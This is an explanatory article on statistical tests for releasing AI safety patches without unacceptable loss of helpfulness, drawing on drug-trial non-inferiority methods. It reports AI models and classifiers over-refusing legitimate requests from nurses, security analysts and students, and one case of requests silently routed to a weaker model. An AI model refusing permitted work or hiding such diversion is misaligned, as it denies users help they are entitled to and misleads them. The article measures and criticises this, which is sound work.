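# Statistical acceptance criteria for AI safety patches that must not degrade helpfulness

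## What a safety patch has to show before release

Statistical acceptance criteria for AI safety patches are rules that a developer writes before testing a patch to set which results are good enough for release. A safety patch is a change to a deployed model, its instructions or its filters that is meant to reduce a specified harm. A patch that makes a system refuse more dangerous requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too, and a developer who measures only refusals of dangerous requests will miss this. Much of the statistics comes from drug regulators, who have long had to judge treatments that may be better in one respect and worse in another.

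Suppose the developer of a chatbot for the general public discovers that some users can get it to explain how to make a poison or break into a company's network. The developer builds a patch, and the patched chatbot refuses most of these requests. But it could well also refuse a nurse who asks what dose of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing in order to stay below it, a security analyst who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart, or a novelist who wants to write a convincing poisoning.

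It is well documented that models sometimes refuse to help security analysts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate prompts that student teams wrote while defending live computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off a computer's weak points before an attacker finds them. These figures count vague answers that avoided actionable detail as refusals.

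### Kinds of patch and what they cost

One way to patch a model is to train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied why this also makes models refuse harmless requests. A request for help with a fake video testimonial contains harmless phrases, such as "create a video" and "can you help me", and the model learns to associate those with refusal too. The researchers removed the harmful content from the training requests and gave the model what remained. The model refused under 4% of these harmless leftovers before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the researchers mixed ordinary questions and answers into the training, it still refused 71%.

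Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, also found that refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that sound toxic rose together during training. "How to kill a python process", for example, is a question about stopping a computer program. By the end, two of their three models rejected more than 90% of toxic prompts and more than 20% of the harmless ones. The rate of false refusals also depends on how the developer retrains the model. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for refusing gave fewer false refusals than models trained on refusal statements, and this held for safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

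A quicker patch adds a line to the system instructions, the text a model receives before each conversation. A line such as "Do not discuss lethal doses" may make the model refuse a nurse as readily as a poisoner. Adding another line to say that the users are authorized professionals may backfire. Campbell and colleagues found that the models they tested refused 21.8% of prompts containing a statement of authorization, against 11.6% of the others. Rewording the first group to omit the authorization lowered refusals to 13.7%. Those statements came from users, and the researchers are only guessing that a developer's own instruction would have the same effect.

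The developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags. For example, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but has the drawback of "flagging benign requests more often" during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not report how much more often. Some of these false alarms are deliberate. The company sets its classifiers to catch a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band a "safety margin", which is different from the margin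 of a statistical test, the largest loss a developer will accept.

Some systems refuse flagged requests, while others route them to a less capable model. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. That seems right, but the nurse still gets weaker help than the new model could give. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A revised classifier that August cut biology-related diversions by about 85%, and Anthropic expected this to help with questions about lab results and symptoms and with healthcare professionals' clinical tasks. Anthropic still uses routing. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists Opus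 4.8 as the fallback for flagged cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 for biology, and the company offers verification programs to professionals whose work suffers.

Routing can also be hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first routed certain requests about building AI systems to a weaker model without telling users, and that Anthropic made the switch visible after researchers complained. Other safeguards delay replies. OpenAI warns users of some of its models that requests involving cybersecurity or biology may need additional checks, and offers a retry on a faster model that may be less capable. A developer who counts only explicit refusals would record no loss in any of these cases.

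Over-refusal therefore has to cover more than open refusals. Here it means declining, blocking or diverting a request that deserves an answer under the developer's own policy. This definition leaves a loophole, because if the policy itself sends all biology questions to the weaker model, diverting the nurse's question doesn't count as over-refusal. The developer should therefore choose harmless test requests based on what is actually harmful, regardless of what the filter catches.

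### Measuring the change

The comparison needs a reference model, usually the version now in service. Suppose the developer puts 500 harmful requests to the reference chatbot and it gives a forbidden answer to 60 of them. Its harm rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a response the policy forbids, is 12%. The patched version gives 10 forbidden answers, a harm rate of 2%. The developer also needs a set of benign requests, to find the share that each version over-refuses. (Deciding what counts as a refusal or a forbidden answer is a problem in itself.)

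Neither rate can substitute for the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both across 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of benign prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Another, Qwen-2.5-7B, was below 1% on both measures. Lu and colleagues saw the two kinds of refusal rise together, but they followed single models through safety training, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas compared models from different makers with different training. Patching a model is much more like what Lu and colleagues studied. The developer therefore has reason to expect some loss of helpfulness, but also some reason to hope that a better patch would avoid it.

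Test results vary by chance because any set of prompts is only a sample of what users might ask. Statisticians therefore start with a null hypothesis, a claim they reject only if the data provide enough evidence against it. For the harm rate, the natural null hypothesis is that the patch has no effect. They also report a confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. They usually use a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. In the example, the harm rate fell by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 13. Zero is well outside this interval, so the developer can reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the patch reduces harm on requests like these.

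The conclusion could still be wrong. A false approval releases a patch that should have failed, perhaps because the fall in harm was a fluke or because nurses lose more help than the developer meant to allow. A false rejection holds back a patch that was good enough, so the dangerous answers continue. Regulators put a firm limit on the risk of false approval. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a drug company that uses a 95% interval to show that its treatment is better has a 2.5% chance of reaching that conclusion falsely.

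### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

Out of 200 benign requests, the reference model refuses 8 and the patched model refuses 12. A conventional test of the null hypothesis that the patch has not changed the refusal rate gives a p-value of about 0.36, well above the customary threshold of 0.05. If the patch had changed nothing, a gap at least this large would still occur about a third of the time. The developer could report "no significant increase in over-refusal" in the release notes, but that result alone does not justify releasing the patch.

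The interval gives a different impression. Refusals went from 4% to 6%, a rise of 2 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples, the 95% interval is

2 ± 1.96 × √(4 × 96/200 + 6 × 94/200) ≈ 2 ± 4.3 percentage points,

or from about −2.3 to +6.3. The patch may have made the chatbot slightly more helpful. It may also have pushed refusals from 4% to over 10%, so that more than one legitimate request in ten now fails. The test has excluded neither no loss nor a serious one. (Both versions answered the same prompts, so the developer could compare them prompt by prompt, which usually narrows the interval.)

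Treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of no difference is an old mistake in medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so evidence of absence requires an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters.

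*Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* puts the risk of wrongly declaring two treatments similar at up to 95% when the declaration rests on a non-significant result. A conventional test comes out significant 5% of the time when there is no difference at all, and hardly more often when a real loss exists but the sample is far too small to reveal it. In the second case, nearly 95% of tests come out non-significant, and each of those results leads to a false approval. The chatbot test is somewhat stronger, but if the patch had doubled over-refusal from 4% to 8%, a test on 200 prompts would still miss the change about six times in ten.

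Requiring "no significant difference" also rewards developers for testing less. With 200 prompts per version, refusals could rise from 8 to 17 (4% to 8.5%) and the patch would still pass. With 50 prompts per version, they could rise from 2 to 7 (4% to 14%). A very large test has the opposite problem. On 100,000 prompts per version, a rise from 4.0% to 4.2% is statistically significant, so the rule would reject the patch even though most people would accept such a small increase in refusals.

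Altman and Bland also give an example of the harm false rejection can do. Together, 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but only five of the trials were statistically significant on their own. As a result, doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value. A developer who treats a small, inconclusive test of harm as proof that a patch does nothing would repeat that mistake.

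### Two claims, and the trouble with a single score

A release decision therefore needs positive evidence for two separate claims: that the patch reduces the harm it was built to reduce, and that it does not reduce helpfulness by more than the developer agreed in advance to accept. For the second claim, the null hypothesis should be that the loss is at least as large as the permitted margin, and the developer must produce evidence against it. A result of 12 refusals against 8 then no longer passes by default. With a permitted margin of 3 points, for example, it would fail because its interval reaches 6.3.

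The sum of the two rates can hide a large loss of helpfulness, although it would be simpler to check. Xue and colleagues report a score of this kind. It is labelled an average but is the sum of two means, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers and the share of benign prompts that it refuses, so lower is better. They began with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, which answered about 83% of harmful prompts and refused under 7% of benign ones, for a score of 89.95. After ordinary safety training, the model answered almost no harmful prompts but refused about 90% of benign ones, including nearly 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its score was 90.04, so the two models are about equally good by this measure.

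These are extreme cases from small models, with refusals counted by a crude keyword match. A more realistic worry is a patch that improves the combined score while making the model refuse more benign prompts. The training method that Xue and colleagues propose lowered the score to 32.90, a large improvement. Harmful answers fell to about 4%, but refusals of benign prompts rose from under 7% to more than 28%. The combined score doesn't reveal that rise because the drop in harmful answers outweighs it.

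A plain sum of the rates of harmful answers and refused help treats one percentage point of each as equally bad, whether the harm is a rude joke or instructions for a nerve agent. A weighted sum would make the trade-off explicit, though someone would still have to defend the weights. Preventing a catastrophe may justify frustrating many users, and a developer who thinks a particular danger warrants this can state openly, before the test, that it will accept a larger loss of helpfulness. Anthropic made roughly this kind of choice when it released Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked. It knew legitimate users would find this frustrating but judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

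## Statistical theory: testing for less harm and no unacceptable loss of help

Each of the developer's two claims is about a difference between the versions. Here, h is the patched model's harm rate minus the reference model's, and r is the same difference for over-refusal rates.

### The hypotheses

The developer needs a superiority test for harm and a non-inferiority test for over-refusal. A superiority test succeeds if it shows that the new version is better than the reference. A non-inferiority test succeeds if it shows that the new version is not worse than the reference by the margin, M, or more. An equivalence test succeeds if it shows that the difference is smaller than M in both directions.

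| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority on harm | h ≥ 0 | h < 0 | the whole interval for h is below 0 |
| Non-inferiority on over-refusal | r ≥ M | r < M | the upper end of the interval for r is below M |
| Equivalence on over-refusal | r ≤ −M or r ≥ M | −M < r < M | both ends of the interval for r are between −M and M |

In every row the null hypothesis is the bad news. The value of M has to come from a judgment about users and harms.

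Non-inferiority formulas are often written for good outcomes, such as cures, because many medical trials count those. *Exact-corrected confidence interval for risk difference in noninferiority binomial trials* (2021) gives the hypotheses for both good and bad outcomes. With cures, a new treatment passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference is above −M. A developer who applied that rule to refusals would be checking the lower end of the interval when the upper end is the one that matters. A patch with an interval of 2 to 6 points for the increase in over-refusal would pass, because 2 is above −M.

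For over-refusal, the one-sided test is usually the right one. An equivalence test might block a patch because it makes the chatbot answer more nurses than before, which nobody wants. A sharp fall in refusals may be a warning that the patch has loosened the model, but the harmful prompts test for that directly.

An equivalence test is appropriate when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, a developer might replace an expensive filter with a cheaper one that is meant to behave identically, or replace the grader that decides which answers count as refusals. A new grader that flags fewer refusals is not an improvement if it misses real ones.

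A patch can pass any of these rules even if it measurably reduces help. With a margin of 1 point, an interval from +0.2 to +0.8 for the loss of help is good evidence that the patch reduces help, but by less than the developer agreed to accept. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, admits that this result is counter-intuitive and explains it by distinguishing statistical from practical significance.

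### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave its classic defence in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The problem was how to judge whether a new formulation of a drug, such as a generic copy, delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. Schuirmann split the null hypothesis into two, one that the new formulation delivers too little and one that it delivers too much. A regulator concludes that the formulations are equivalent only after rejecting both. In Schuirmann's account, experts in medicine and pharmacology set the limits for too little and too much, not the statistician.

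Schuirmann was arguing against the standard practice of the time, which a careful developer might well reinvent. Investigators tested for any difference at all and, if the result was not significant, checked that the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the limit. The second check stops very small studies from passing, but the method can wrongly fail precise ones. With limits of ±20 units, a small study and an observed difference of 10, the formulations count as equivalent under the old method if the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 6. They do not if the standard error is 2, because the difference of 10 is then significant, even though the true difference is almost certainly between 5 and 15, well inside the limits. Under TOST, the formulations count as equivalent when the standard error is 2 but not when it is 6.

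The old method also did not control the risk of false approval. Schuirmann calculated that this risk could reach about 6% in a study of 12 people and about 12% in one of roughly a hundred, and that its maximum would approach 20% in larger studies. With TOST, the risk never exceeds the level the investigator sets.

Hauck and Anderson's rival method was more powerful than TOST, but Schuirmann thought it unacceptable as it stood. Its p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 fails both tests by a wide margin, yet it would pass by this method with a p-value of 0.04. Schuirmann's principle that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence is a good one for developers too.

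TOST uses two tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains. Running more tests usually adds chances to wrongly reject a true null hypothesis. But TOST's two null hypotheses are that the difference is below −M and that it is above M. They can't both be true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected.

### A 90% or a 95% interval

Schuirmann showed that passing both one-sided tests at a 5% error rate is the same as having the ordinary 90% interval lie entirely inside the limits. This is because each test concerns only one end of the interval, and a 90% interval leaves 5% outside at each end. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% outside at each end, so it corresponds to one-sided tests with a 2.5% error rate.

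*Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* describes a dispute among statisticians over whether to use a 90% or a 95% confidence interval. Those who favour the 90% interval say that if the intended error rate is 5%, a 95% interval halves it and lowers power, the chance that a good treatment passes, by about 10%. The European Medicines Agency wants 95% intervals for superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence alike. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but differ over how much risk of false approval to accept.

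For a safety patch, the 95% interval seems the better default because the developer can apply one standard to both harm and over-refusal. It requires about 23% more prompts than a 90% interval for the same 90% power, a modest increase given that prompts are mostly not scarce, unlike patients in clinical trials. A 90% interval is defensible if the developer commits to it beforehand, but switching to it after the patch fails with the 95% interval simply doubles the permitted risk of wrongly accepting the patch.

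### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

When both versions answer the same benign prompts, each prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | Patched model refuses | Patched model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model refuses** | a | c |
| **Reference model answers** | b | d |

Here b counts the newly refused prompts and c the newly answered ones. Out of N prompts, the patched model refuses a + b and the reference model refuses a + c. The a's cancel, and the estimated change in over-refusal is

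r̂ = (b − c)/N.

To find how far chance could move this estimate, score each prompt +1 if the patch newly refuses it, −1 if the patch newly answers it and 0 if the verdict stays the same. The average score is r̂. The square of the score is 1 for every prompt whose verdict changed and 0 for the rest, so the average square is the discordance rate, D = (b + c)/N, the share of prompts on which the two versions get different verdicts. The variance of a score is its average square minus the square of its average, or D − r². Averaging over N prompts divides this by N:

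standard error of r̂ = √((D − r²)/N) ≈ √(D/N).

The developer can usually ignore r² because it is tiny. If r is 1 percentage point, r² is 0.0001. The number of verdicts that change in either direction is what matters, even if the changes cancel out.

In the earlier example, refusals rose from 8 to 12 out of 200, and the unpaired interval ran from −2.3 to +6.3 points. Now suppose the two versions have 6 refused prompts in common, so b = 6 and c = 2. The interval shrinks to about −0.8 to +4.8. The patch would still fail with a 3-point margin, but by less.

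Pairing helps more when the two versions agree more often. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a study of medical tests, gives a range for the discordance rate, the share of cases where two tests disagree. The range runs from the difference between the two tests' rates to the value expected if their results were unrelated. For two versions that each refuse 4% of benign prompts, that is 0 to about 7.7%. At the upper end, pairing gains nothing over using separate sets of prompts. A patch normally leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, so there is reason to hope for a much lower rate.

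The same arithmetic applies to other comparisons of AI systems. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. In one comparison, two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, 18 in one direction and 17 in the other. With that much disagreement, a gap would have had to be at least 8.3 points to have an 80% chance of being significant. Other comparisons in the study had disagreement rates of 2.5% to 7.5%, which would lower that minimum to roughly 3 to 5 points at 200 questions.

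For harm, where the null hypothesis is no improvement, the standard paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the prompts whose verdict changes between versions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a coin-tossing problem. If the patch has no effect, a changed verdict is as likely to go from harmful to safe as from safe to harmful. Suppose 23 verdicts change, 19 to safe and 4 to harmful. A fair coin tossed 23 times would give 19 or more heads about 0.13% of the time.

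The lopsidedness of the changes matters as much as the size of the improvement. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains that, in planning clinical trials, the test's power depends on the share of discordant pairs that favour the new treatment. A patch that made 60 answers safe and 45 harmful would have the same net gain of 15 as the 19-to-4 patch, but the gain would not be statistically significant.

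McNemar's test is unsuitable for over-refusal because its null hypothesis is a change of zero, and the developer needs to reject a change of M. The simplest fix is to measure how many standard errors r̂ lies below M. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a more careful version by Nam, which estimates the variance assuming the null hypothesis is true and has become standard for planning sample sizes. Tango derived the corresponding confidence intervals.

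This refinement matters when few verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares prompts on pairs of problems, one flawed and one valid, and a good model should flag only the flawed one. On one set of 20 valid problems, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none under either prompt. The short formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, but the study's interval runs from −16 to +16 points. When a patch changes no verdicts, the upper limit in Tango's method is 3.84/(N + 3.84), so even such a patch would need 381 benign prompts to pass with a margin of 1 point.

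### Working out the number of prompts

The patch passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin:

r̂ + z_α × standard error < M,

where z_α is 1.96 for a 2.5% risk of false approval. Let β be the risk of false rejection the developer will tolerate, so that the power is 1 − β. For the patch to pass with that probability, the true change r has to be far enough below M to leave room for two things: the half-width of the interval, and bad luck in the estimate. The room needed is z_α + z_β standard errors, where z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Putting in √(D/N) for the standard error and solving for N gives

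N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × D / (M − r)².

If the patch causes no loss, r is zero and the denominator is the margin squared. Halving the margin then quadruples the number of prompts needed, and halving the discordance rate halves it. The same formula applies to testing superiority on harm, with the expected fall in harm in place of M − r.

Axelsson notes that investigators commonly plan for 80% power in superiority trials, and that a common recommendation for non-inferiority and equivalence trials is 90%. Axelsson also warns that planning on a true difference of zero can be a mistake. A safety patch normally makes a model a little less helpful, and even when the loss is well within the margin, showing that it is takes a much larger test than if there were no loss.

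An equivalence test needs more prompts than this formula gives. *Some theory on equivalence trials* starts from the rule that the whole interval must lie between the limits. This means that the estimate itself must fall in a narrower band, from −M + z_α standard errors to M − z_α standard errors. Suppose the true difference is zero and the developer has used the one-sided formula for 80% power. The estimate then lands above the band 20% of the time and below it another 20% of the time. It can't do both at once, so the risks add up and the test has only 60% power. To get 80%, each side may fail only 10% of the time, which means replacing z_β with the z for half of β:

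N ≈ (z_α + z_β/2)² × D / M²,

where z_β/2 is 1.28 for 80% power and 1.64 for 90%. A developer who wants to show equivalence at 90% power needs about 24% more prompts than one who wants to show non-inferiority.

### Requiring every test to pass

The release rule combines at least two tests, but the developer doesn't need to make each one stricter to compensate if the patch must pass them all. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for a buyer inspecting goods. In Berger's example, an upholstery fabric had to meet nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, limited shrinkage and fire resistance. Berger proposed testing each standard separately at the same error rate α and accepting the fabric only if it passed every test.

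The proof is short. Suppose the patch deserves to fail. Then at least one of the null hypotheses is true, say the one about over-refusal. A patch that passes every test has to pass the over-refusal test, so it cannot pass them all more often than it passes that one:

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the over-refusal test) ≤ α.

The same argument works if the null hypothesis about harm is the true one. It also works for any number of tests, whether or not their results are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the overall null hypothesis is a union (at least one of the individual null hypotheses is true) and the developer releases the patch only in the intersection (every test succeeds).

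Berger also showed that, for one-sided standards and under mild conditions, the worst-case risk is exactly α. It occurs when a product just misses one standard and far exceeds all the others. An example is a patch that eliminates the harm so thoroughly that it is almost certain to pass the harm test, but raises over-refusal by exactly the margin. Such a patch has a 2.5% chance of release, and safety patches may often resemble it.

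A patch that fails on both counts is much less likely to be released. If it does nothing about harm and raises over-refusal by exactly the margin, and the two results are independent, its chance of release is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. Relaxing each test to a significance level of about 16% would still keep this risk at 2.5%, but it would give a patch that eliminates the harm and raises over-refusal by the margin a 16% chance of release.

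An equivalence test's actual risk of wrongly declaring equivalence can be lower than its stated limit. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) calls the actual worst-case risk the test's size and the upper limit on that risk its level. Berger's result about the exact size does not cover standards with both an upper and a lower limit. In an example with two equivalence tests, *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) found that the usual procedure was quite conservative, and that running each test at about 7.9% raised the overall risk to 5%. A developer with several equivalence requirements and few prompts might find this adjustment worth the added complexity.

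A rule that requires success on only one of several measures makes it more likely that a useless patch will pass. Suppose the developer tests a patch on five kinds of harm, each with a 2.5% false-positive rate, and counts it a success if any of the five shows a significant improvement. If the results are independent, a patch with no effect will pass about 12% of the time. In its guidance on trials with multiple endpoints, the FDA warns that false conclusions become more likely as the number of measures grows. An earlier draft of that guidance lists "co-primary" endpoints, where the drug must succeed on all of them, among the cases in which this risk is not inflated.

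The one-success rule is called a union-intersection test, and people confuse it with the intersection-union test. After one online discussion, Berger pointed out that commenters had credited him with the wrong one. He explained in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) that each test in the union-intersection method must run at an error rate below α for the overall rate to be α.

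Many release decisions mix the two rules. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, worked out the error rates for product changes at Spotify, the music streaming company. In the basic version of their rule, the company ships a change if at least one "success" metric improves significantly and every "guardrail" metric passes a non-inferiority test. They proved two lemmas that show where the corrections belong:

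- If one success among M tests is enough, each test should run at α/M. The chance of passing is at least as high as for any single test, so power needs no correction.
- If all M tests must succeed, each can run at α, but each needs power of 1 − β/M. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, M × β/M = β.

The guardrail tests and the combined success test must all pass, so with G guardrails each test needs power of 1 − β/(G + 1). Suppose a patch targets three kinds of harm, any one of which would justify release, and the developer checks over-refusal on two sets of benign prompts. For an overall 2.5% risk of false approval and 90% power, each harm test uses a significance level of about 0.8%, each over-refusal test uses 2.5%, and all of them need about 97% power.

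Without the power correction, adding guardrails quickly raises the chance of rejecting a good patch. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that with ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a change that harms none of them passes them all less than 11% of the time. A developer who adds a benign test set for every profession, and sizes each as if it were the only one, will reject nearly every good patch and come under pressure to waive the rule.

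Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric get significantly worse, even if it passes its non-inferiority test. This is a sensible check for metrics that nobody expected to change, but applying it to over-refusal would largely defeat the purpose of a margin. The patch with an interval from +0.2 to +0.8 would fail, although the developer had agreed to accept a loss of up to 1 point.

### A worked release test

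Suppose the developer has chosen a margin of 1 percentage point, a 2.5% risk of false approval and 90% power for each test. The square of 1.96 + 1.28 is about 10.5. If the developer expects 3% of benign prompts to change verdict and the patch to cause no net loss, the benign set needs

N ≈ 10.5 × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 3,150 prompts.

If the patch really raises over-refusal by 0.5 point, the distance to the margin halves and the developer needs four times as many, about 12,600. It can therefore take a very large sample to show that a loss is within the agreed margin.

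The harm test needs far fewer prompts. Suppose the patch lowers the harm rate by 4 points and the verdict changes on 6% of the harmful prompts. The short formula gives 394 prompts. The square of the difference is no longer negligible here, and subtracting it from the discordance rate, as in the full variance, reduces this to about 385.

These numbers give each test 90% power, but the patch has to pass both. If the results are independent, a patch that lives up to the assumptions passes about 81% of the time. To guarantee 90% overall, the developer could give each test 95% power, which takes about 3,900 benign prompts and 475 harmful ones. An uneven split is cheaper. Allowing a 1% risk of false rejection on harm and 9% on over-refusal takes about 670 harmful prompts and 3,270 benign ones, or some 430 fewer in all. (This assumes that both kinds of prompt cost the same. Good harmful prompts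 may need expert authors, which would shift the balance back.)

These figures all depend on a guess about discordance. If 5% of benign verdicts change instead of 3%, the required sample size rises from 3,150 to about 5,250. Some clinical trials count the discordant pairs partway through, without looking at which treatment they favour, and adjust the sample size accordingly. The European Medicines Agency advises against such adjustments in non-inferiority trials unless the method reliably controls the error rate, because they can substantially raise the risk of false approval. A developer can more simply estimate discordance on a separate pilot set and then discard those prompts.

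Now suppose the developer runs the test on 3,200 benign prompts. The patched model newly refuses 60 and newly answers 44. The discordance rate is 104/3,200, or 3.25%, close to what the developer expected. The change in over-refusal is

(60 − 44)/3,200 = 0.5 percentage points,

with a standard error of about 0.32 points and a 95% interval from about −0.1 to +1.1.

The interval includes zero, so the increase is not statistically significant (McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.12), and the developer would release the patch under the "no significant difference" rule. The patch fails under the non-inferiority rule because the interval extends past 1 point. The p-value against a loss of 1 point is about 0.06, above the 0.025 the developer required. The patch would also fail with a 90% interval, whose upper end is about 1.02.

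If the rule only required the estimate to be below the margin, a patch with a true loss of exactly 1 point would pass about half the time. The developer may still find the actual rule harsh, since the best estimate is only half the permitted loss. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) reports a similar problem with AI systems that sort requests into categories and handle only the confident cases alone. When the researchers picked the confidence threshold from the estimated accuracy, the system fell short of its promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that used a statistical bound met the promised accuracy in all 190. Their setting is tougher than a single release test, because choosing the best-looking of many thresholds adds an optimistic bias.

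Failing the test does not show that the true loss exceeds 1 point. Axelsson would call the result inconclusive, and warns that investigators often present such results as support for non-inferiority. If the true loss is 0.5 point, a test of this size had only about a 35% chance of passing. The developer could run a new test, which would need about 13,700 prompts at the observed discordance. The developer should not add prompts to the old test a few hundred at a time until it passes, because every extra look is another chance of false approval. It may be less work to read the 60 newly refused prompts first. If most of them are, say, nurses' questions about sedatives, the developer can repair that part of the patch and test it again on fresh prompts.

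## Drug trials: how regulators set the margin and what they dispute

In the worked release test, the developer simply picked a margin of 1 percentage point, but a drug company has to justify its margin to a regulator before the trial starts. The American and European agencies have published documents on what justifies a margin, but disagree with each other and with the industry's statisticians on some of the main points.

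### Why companies test new drugs against old ones

The most direct way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo. If patients on the drug do better than chance would explain, the drug works, and no evidence from outside the trial is needed. But doctors can't ethically give heart attack patients a placebo when an existing drug would save some of their lives, so the company compares its drug with the existing one, called the active control. Beating the active control would show that the new drug works, but a drug can be worth having without being more effective, for example if it has milder side effects or is easier to take. Most of these trials therefore aim for non-inferiority.

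The trouble is that two drugs can perform equally well because neither of them does anything. Since 1985, US regulations have required a company that claims similarity to explain why anyone should believe both drugs worked. The agency's fullest account of how to do this is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which is guidance and does not bind companies. As the FDA points out there, the conclusion of a non-inferiority trial depends on something the trial does not measure, namely whether the active control had its usual effect on these particular patients. (This is the drug regulators' version of assay sensitivity, the ability of a test to reveal a difference when one exists.)

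A trial comparing the new drug, the old drug and a placebo would measure it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients go without a treatment known to work. The design can be acceptable when the disease is short-lived or progresses slowly and a few weeks on a placebo would do no lasting damage.

### Two questions, two margins

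The FDA defines two margins for trials that compare a new drug with an existing one, called the active control. M1 is the active control's entire benefit over a placebo. If the company shows that its drug falls short of the active control by less than M1, the drug must have some benefit over a placebo, so it works. M2 is the largest loss against the active control that is clinically acceptable. In one of the FDA's examples, the active control cures 40% of patients and a placebo 30%, so M1 is 10 percentage points. If doctors insist that a new drug keep at least half of that benefit, M2 is 5 points.

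If the trial's 95% interval for the loss is −1 to 4 points, the new drug passes on both counts. If the interval is 1 to 8, the drug works, but the loss may be larger than doctors would accept. If the interval is 2 to 12, the trial provides no good evidence that the drug works.

M2 can never be larger than M1. If the old drug's whole benefit is 10 points, a placebo would pass a test with a margin of 12. The limit applies even when doctors might reasonably think that a loss of 12 points hardly matters, as with some mild complaints.

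The FDA treats M1 as a hard limit and M2 as a softer one. An interval that extends past M1 is like a p-value above 0.05 in a placebo trial, and the agency would rarely accept it. It may still accept a trial that narrowly misses M2, such as one that was planned to rule out losing more than 50% of the old drug's benefit but rules out only losses greater than 52%. This flexibility is reasonable for a regulator that has other evidence to weigh. A developer who copied it would no longer have a strict acceptance criterion, because the margin could be loosened after the results were known.

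### The fixed-margin method

The usual method for deriving a margin from past trials has three steps, which the European Medicines Agency illustrates with invented numbers. In its example, past trials compared the existing drug with a placebo and found a benefit of 13 units, with a 95% interval of [10, 16].

The company first takes the lower end of that interval, 10, as the old drug's benefit, which is deliberately pessimistic because the best estimate is 13. It then decides how much of that benefit the new drug must keep. If the new drug must keep at least 60%, it may lose up to 40%, so the margin is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. Finally, the company runs the new trial and checks that the whole 95% interval for the difference (new minus old) lies above −4. In the example, the new drug does better by 5 units, with an interval of [−1, 11], so it passes. The trial does not show that the new drug is better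 than the old one, because the interval includes zero.

The 60% is a minimum. If the old drug's true benefit is 13 rather than 10, a loss of 4 units leaves 69% of it. Statisticians also call this the 95%-95% method, after its two 95% intervals.

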